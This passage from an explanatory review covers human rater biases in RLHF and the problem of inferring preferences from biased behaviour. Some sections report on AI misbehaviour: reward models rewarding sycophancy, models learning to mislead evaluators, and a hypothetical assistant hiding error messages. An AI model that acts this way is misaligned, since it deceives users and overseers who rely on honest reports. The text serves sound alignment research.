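Shuffling the order of the answers can't remove the effect of length, because length is part of the answer. People often choose longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* the tendency was strongest in Hindi, where people judged the longer answer more relevant 85.6% of the time. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, so this tendency doesn't prove a bias. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or can't evaluate the content may fall back on "longer is better".

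In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from substance by having an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model scored answers with them higher (+0.36).

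The training data partly explain why the reward models favoured features that people disliked, even though the models had learnt from human choices. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Such features can accompany real quality in ordinary answers, and a reward model may then score the feature instead of the quality. A reward model can therefore have a stronger bias than any of its raters.

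The usual statistical correction adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

gap in perceived quality = gap in quality + c × extra words

With enough comparisons, developers can estimate c and subtract its effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two AI models' answers, and the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emotional tone and emoji. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to an AI judge.

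The correction removes every effect associated with length, including any real benefit. Suppose each extra word provides information worth 0.004 and also adds 0.01 through Mara's bias. The estimate of c is then 0.014. Subtracting 0.014 per word makes an answer with 100 more words look no better than the shorter one, although it is actually better by 0.4. The votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of c is bias.

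### Agreement with the rater

In several experiments, people rated an AI model more highly when it took their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two such studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. Participants rated sycophantic answers, which told them they were right, 9% higher in quality than other answers.

For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same AI model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without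 special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

The participants never had to choose between a true answer and a pleasant one, and they may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement. People also don't want unlimited agreement. The most agreeable version scored no better than the one without instructions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings generally peaked at supportive but balanced answers, then fell as the flattery increased. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

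A moderate bias is enough to affect training. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, weak training increases agreement with a user's false belief when the average log-odds of the agreeing answer beating the correcting one is above zero. The agreeing answer can win most comparisons and still have a negative average, because a few pairs in which it almost always loses can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly. For example, it might win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but be so absurd in the tenth that it wins only 1% of the time. It would then win 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds would be 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak training would reduce agreement.

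Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong answer. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

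Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 too high relative to the correcting ones, the penalty is 0.5. But applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false and having a program that reliably detects agreement. They have not tested it in training. It might be easier to have someone other than the user rate the replies, since a user who holds the false belief is likely to approve of replies that repeat it. They conjecture that this would help, but that is also untested.

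In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### Confident tone

People also use an answer's tone to judge whether it is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI system accepted 59% of its wrong statements. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to only those statements, acceptance fell to 34%. When the system instead hedged based on its own uncertainty, acceptance of wrong and right statements fell by similar amounts, though neither drop was statistically significant.

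The participants were not comparing answers for training, so this is only indirect evidence about raters. But a rater who can't check the facts will probably also penalise an honest "I'm not sure", and a reward model would then learn to score certainty above accuracy. A regression on tone has the same weakness as one on length, because confidence is often justified. To separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy, developers need some ratings from people who know whether the answer is correct.

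### Judging only what is visible

A rater may see only part of what an AI system has done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 to the user if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know to fix it. An untouched computer is worth 0. A rater who sees no error thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so they value the result at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The reward model learns to score hiding a failure 3.5 higher than showing it, although hiding it is 1 worse for the user. The rater's 10% estimate may have been accurate before training, but training on that reward makes hidden failures common.

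Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system appears to perform better than it does. They call the other danger overjustification, in which the system gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for example by filling its logs with needless detail. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, a system that is optimal for the learnt reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults.

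Developers who know what the rater believes can sometimes correct the resulting error. If they also know that an untouched computer is worth 0, they can work back from the rating of −0.5 to a value of −5 for a hidden failure. If they don't know what an untouched computer is worth, the ratings also fit a value of −1 for an untouched computer and +4 for a hidden failure. More ratings can't show which values are right as long as the rater can't tell a hidden failure from an untouched computer.

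*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a related effect with human evaluators. In question answering and programming, training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less.

### Raters with different aims

Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled choices of many raters, without identifying who made which choice. Suppose raters compare a frank, a tactful and a flattering reply to someone's business plan, and none of them makes a mistake. 55% care most about accuracy and rank the replies frank, tactful, flattering. The other 45% care most about kindness and rank them tactful, flattering, frank.

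*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count when all pairs are compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to another answer.

| Reply | Beats frank | Beats tactful | Beats flattering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
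| Frank | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Flattering | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model ranks the tactful reply first, the frank one second and the flattering one last, an order that no rater holds. The best-fitting scores put the tactful reply 0.53 above the frank one, which implies that it wins 63% of their comparisons, but it wins only 45%. Ranking the tactful reply first may be a sensible compromise, but it depends on which replies the developers included. Without the flattering reply, the frank one would rank first.

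The method also rewards raters who misreport their preferences. If the raters who care about accuracy claimed to prefer the flattering reply to the tactful one, the method would rank the frank reply first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a less visible harm, in which a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off users to say less about grants for poor students.

A reward model can't always follow the majority on each pair either, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. According to work by Ge and colleagues described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model that can only add up weighted features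 of an answer may even reverse a pair that every rater ranks the same way.

Some raters may have no stable preference to pool. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0.

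These inconsistencies don't average out, because the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing them would produce a better reward model, and doing so might exclude people who are more permissive for good reasons.

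### Whether correcting the ratings improves the model

Horter and colleagues' method gives less weight to choices that a second AI model flags as biased. When biased choices outnumbered correct ones by three to one, the method raised the share of correct answers from 1.8% to 67.6%. At five to one, the share with this method was 53.5%. With equal numbers of biased and correct choices, it was 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for standard training.

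The improvement depended on whether the second model could recognise the bias. Where it identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four kinds of bias where it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most. The researchers generated the biased choices themselves, from questions with known best answers. The results show that a good model of rater bias can greatly improve training, but they don't show that anyone has such a model for real raters, such as people comparing two replies to a business plan.

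Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature is marked as worse. On average, their reward models then disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favoured flattery slightly less than people did and the correction widened that gap.

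Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Expressions of doubt take up space, so a penalty on length discourages them. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the correction a success.

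Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, because the harm appears only in the answers that the newly trained model produces. They recommend checking those answers for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and flattery together. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough published evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another.

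## Telling a bias from a preference

An observer who knows a person's bias can often correct for it, and knowing the kind of bias helps even when its strength is uncertain. But most of the corrections so far relied on already knowing what the person wanted or what the bias was. An observer who knows neither has to infer both from the same behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to do this.

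### Two unknowns behind every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all of a person's reasoning and biases. A planner and a reward function explain a person if the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy.

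Suppose the café and the donut shop are next door to Nora. She always eats at the café if it is open, has a donut if only the donut shop is open, and goes hungry if both are closed. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

| Planner | Reward (café, donut, going hungry) | What a system acting on the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 6, 4, 0 | take her to the café |
| Takes the worst option | −6, −4, 0 | keep her hungry |
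| Follows a fixed routine and ignores rewards | 0, 0, 0 | anything, since nothing matters |
| Takes the best option | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | copy her |

The routine in the third row would produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards, so every reward function fits every person. The fourth row is the strict version of revealed preference. It gives the smoker a reward of 1 for each cigarette and counts nothing as a mistake.

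Watching Nora in new environments would not help, because all four explanations predict the same behavior everywhere. If the observer could be sure that she plans well, though, seeing her in enough different environments would remove most of the ambiguity about her rewards.

A system with no information about which reward is right can't rule out a large loss by being cautious either. If rewards run from −1 to 1, picking the wrong one of two meals can leave Nora 2 worse off. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 1, and no other rule can guarantee a lower limit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, in which any policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

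### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

- Anyone who has a planner and a reward can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
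- The routine with zero rewards consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the simplest possible pair. The same is true of the reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
- Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes very little code. The opposite reward is therefore about as simple as the true one.
- A realistic account has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need many such details, so it is longer than the pairs that explain nothing.

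The last step is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating biases from preferences. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, found the submitted version's assumption about complexity poorly justified, but raised the paper's score after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no experiments with people.

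The third step doesn't depend on that conjecture, but pairs that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. A common rule halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of code. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the opposite reward starts out about a thousand times less likely than the true one. But the difference depends on the programming language, and in some languages the opposite pair would be shorter. The NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that the results mean little if the allowance for extra code is large.

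*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, explains that two theories which always make the same predictions never change in relative probability, so the observer keeps whatever odds it started with. This is harmless if the observer only needs to predict what Nora will do, because either theory will do, but helping her depends entirely on the starting odds.

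### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preference inference is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

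Assuming that people usually do fairly well by their own standards rules out an anti-rational Nora. It doesn't help distinguish a contented smoker from one who wants to quit. If anything, it favours the wrong answer for the one who wants to quit, because a contented smoker would be acting perfectly rationally. In practice, the hard cases are pairs like the two smokers, where both planners are believable.

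The smoker's own statements can help. Suppose the observer thinks the two kinds of smoker are equally common, that 80% of those who want to quit express regret, and that 20% of contented smokers do so because others expect it. Hearing regret then raises the probability that this smoker wants to quit from 50% to 80%. But if contented smokers expressed regret just as often, the observer would learn nothing from hearing it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is another kind of behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption about when people mean what they say.

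People's views of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their values. These are good reasons not to treat a single statement as final, but regret is still useful evidence. A smoker who expresses regret for years, to different people, provides much better evidence than one who mentions it once.

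An observer could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want money and trust the odds of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites on this hand, but both lead her to call, through different calculations. If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she relied on the cards or the opponent's manner. For a human player, the observer would first have to know what the signals in her brain mean.

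A task with a known reward is often easier to arrange. If Nora wants money and takes $10 instead of $5, she is not someone who picks the worst option. The observer can then use what it has learned about her planner in tasks where it doesn't know the reward.

This works only if Dana plans the same way in both tasks. On average, people show less present bias about money than about other rewards. An observer who learned Dana's planner from her choices about money would therefore correct too little for present bias when she skipped the gym.

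### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a computer can learn someone's biases without a researcher specifying them. It describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

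The researchers represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network's structure is modeled on the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation. A computer can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network's policy matches the person's.

They tried two algorithms, both of which assume that the person plans in the same way on every map.

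- Algorithm 1 has some tasks with known rewards. It trains the network on 7,000 of these, then freezes it and infers the rewards on 1,000 new maps.
- Algorithm 2 has no known rewards, but assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to copy 7,000 simulated optimal planners. It then infers rewards from 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour, and finally adjusts the network and the rewards together.

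The maps were 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves did not always go in the intended direction. The simulated people were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each of these six kinds had a version without noise and one that made Boltzmann mistakes. The score was the share of the available true reward that a perfect planner collected when it acted on the inferred reward.

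| Method | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planners | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann planners | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts near optimal) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

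The fifth row shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in practice. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the computer found planners and rewards that matched the behaviour, but the rewards were almost useless.

With that outside information, both algorithms beat the two fixed assumptions on average, mainly because each fixed assumption failed for one group of people. For people without noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased walker who still reaches the best square reveals where that square is. The largest gains were for hyperbolic discounters with noise, where Algorithm 1 scored nearly 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%. For overconfident people with noise, Algorithm 1 did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption.

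The last row is the main reason for the researchers' own doubts. For an optimal walker, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. It also beat both algorithms for every biased walker without noise, so the network's approximations lowered the score more than ignoring those biases did. But the exact calculation failed badly when walkers made random mistakes, which pulled its overall average below both algorithms' averages. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might do well in both columns, but the study didn't include one.

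In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He also said the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, so a good score doesn't mean the other inferred values were right. All the people were simulated. Shah and colleagues also call the assumption of one planner for every task very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. Shah told Filan he was not convinced the method would matter for aligning highly capable AI.

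Filan suggested lottery tickets as a real task with a nearly known reward. In standard theory, twice the chance of a prize is worth twice as much, however much the person values the prize. This rule fails for people who distort probabilities. Under the weighting formula from prospect theory with γ = 0.6, a 2% chance feels only about 1.5 times as large as a 1% chance. An observer who relied on lottery tickets would already have to know about that bias.

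### The economists' version of the problem

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice assume that people plan well, but they still can't determine preferences from choices alone. Rawat and Rust explain this by counting unknowns. In a problem with 10 situations and 2 actions, choices supply 10 independent probabilities, but the unknowns include 20 rewards, 180 independent beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor.

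Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that ordinary discounting has the same ambiguity as present bias. If rewards are unrestricted, some set of them fits any choice data at any discount factor. Researchers therefore often pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

Economists deal with this problem by adding assumptions. For beliefs, they usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the real probabilities. Under that assumption, Jonas, who didn't know the noodle shop had closed, appeared to enjoy a long walk. For rewards, economists often assume they know the value of one action, such as doing nothing, in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, predictions can fail when conditions change.

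When the reward is known, choices can instead reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers could assume that players want to win the game, so they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. They used the same strategy as Algorithm 1, but on a real task.

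Researchers find the discount factor using the same kind of evidence as for present bias, a change that affects only the later consequences of a choice. Suppose students will pay $18 more for a textbook when its resale price next year rises by $20. If they correctly expect that price and will certainly sell the book, their yearly discount factor is 0.9.

Abbring and Daljord prove that such a change narrows the discount factor to a limited set of values, but not always to one. For example, an offer that adds a benefit of 10 one month from now and a cost of 10 the month after is worth 10δ − 10δ² today, where δ is the monthly discount factor. If the observer infers from people's choices that they value the offer at 1.6, δ could be 0.8 or 0.2, which describe very different people. A second change with different timing would usually show which value is correct.

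*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that general rules from economic theory can also identify the discount factor. One such rule is that having more of something good never makes a person worse off. With these rules, the observer doesn't need to know the value of any particular action.

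Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing people in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant, if their discount factor and beliefs are known. The result depends on having the right model of how people plan. Rawat and Rust say little work has been done so far on people who plan imperfectly, or on whether their poor choices come from an inability to find the best option or from false beliefs.

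### Discarding suspect choices

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is good for someone without modelling the planner. They record each choice together with its conditions, such as the default, the order of the options or how far ahead the person chose. Option A counts as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any of these conditions.

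Suppose Omar orders lunch from a canteen that offers fruit, fresh cake and stale cake. A day ahead, he ranks them in that order. At the counter, he ranks fresh cake first, then fruit, then stale cake. The criterion counts fruit and fresh cake as better for him than stale cake, but doesn't rank those two against each other. The criterion's rankings can't be circular. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, a person offered all three could never choose any of them.

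To get a fuller ranking, Bernheim and Rangel let the observer discard choices that other evidence shows to be unreliable. Their example is an American in London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car. This doesn't reveal a wish to be run over, because the pedestrian didn't know the car was coming. Evidence about attention, memory or understanding can justify discarding a choice without any judgement about what the person ought to want.

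At the canteen counter, however, Omar knows exactly what he is choosing. We would rank fruit first if we discarded his choice there, and fresh cake first if we discarded his advance order. The criterion doesn't determine which to discard, so his case remains as unresolved as Dana's.

The criterion also handles random mistakes poorly. With β = 1 and the café next door, Nora still picks a donut 12% of the time, so the criterion would never rank the café above a donut. Goldin and Reck's comparison of choices under different defaults avoids this problem by using the share of people who choose each option.

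A bias that affects every choice causes the opposite problem. If the smoker buys cigarettes under all the conditions the observer has seen, the criterion ranks smoking above not smoking. To avoid this, the observer would need to discard every purchase made during a craving, which may be all of them. Deciding which choices to discard is itself one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel require the observer to state it openly and support it with evidence.

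### People who are still learning

Some mistakes come from inexperience and disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. An observer who assumes the early choices reflect the person's tastes will underestimate how much that person likes thrillers.

The paper compares two models of a learner. A *no-regret* learner's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest choice is the best one will eventually do almost as well as the learner. But the learner's choices, like those of a perfectly rational person, don't reveal how much it likes the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers may like nothing else or may like every kind of film equally, so the observer won't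 know what to suggest if the thrillers run out.

A *Boltzmann* learner applies the Boltzmann formula to estimates of the rewards, which gradually become correct. As with any Boltzmann chooser, the full set of rewards can be inferred from how often the learner picks each option. Suppose a viewer's reward for thrillers is 2 higher than for comedies, with β = 1, but the viewer picks between them at random for the first 100 evenings.

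| Evenings observed | Share of thrillers | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 1.96 |

The error shrinks as the early choices become a smaller share of the record. An observer who knew when the learning ended could discard the first 100 evenings and get the right answer much sooner.

The paper's guarantee weakens when the learner rarely takes some option, because the observer has few examples to judge it by. The guarantee also requires a known β. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that an observer can always match a Boltzmann learner's final policy. It concedes that its Boltzmann learner is not a realistic model of a person with limited abilities, since the learner needs accurate values for all the options to make its mistakes at the right rate.

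These results apply only if people learn. Jonas would never learn that a noodle shop had reopened if he stopped walking past it, and the smoker may be no closer to quitting after ten years. An apparent mistake that fades with experience probably came from inexperience, but one that persists could still be either a bias or a preference.

### Which data separate which explanations

More data of the same kind rarely let an observer tell a bias from a preference. The observer needs a situation in which the two lead to different choices.

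| Competing explanations | Data that can separate them | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Careless choices or a weak preference | direct choices between the options, repeated many times | mistakes are random |
| Inexperience or a lasting taste | choices before and after practice | the person keeps trying the alternatives |
| False belief or unusual taste | choices after the person learns the facts | the person believes them |
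| Short planning horizon or steep discounting | a very large reward far away | the person knows that it is there |
| Present bias or dislike of the activity | the same choice made in advance, or an offer of commitment | nothing else has changed in between |
| Loss aversion or a low value for the prize | a choice without risk | the prize is worth the same in both |
| Default effect or preference | the same choice under different defaults | the default is not useful advice |
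| Rational planning or anti-rational planning with the opposite reward | a task with a known reward | the person plans in the same way elsewhere |

An observer could offer the smoker a contract to hand over $100 and get it back after a month without cigarettes. Contented smokers have no reason to sign, because the most they can get back is their own money. Signing is therefore good evidence that the smoker wants to quit. Refusing is much weaker evidence of contentment, because naive smokers who want to quit may refuse too.
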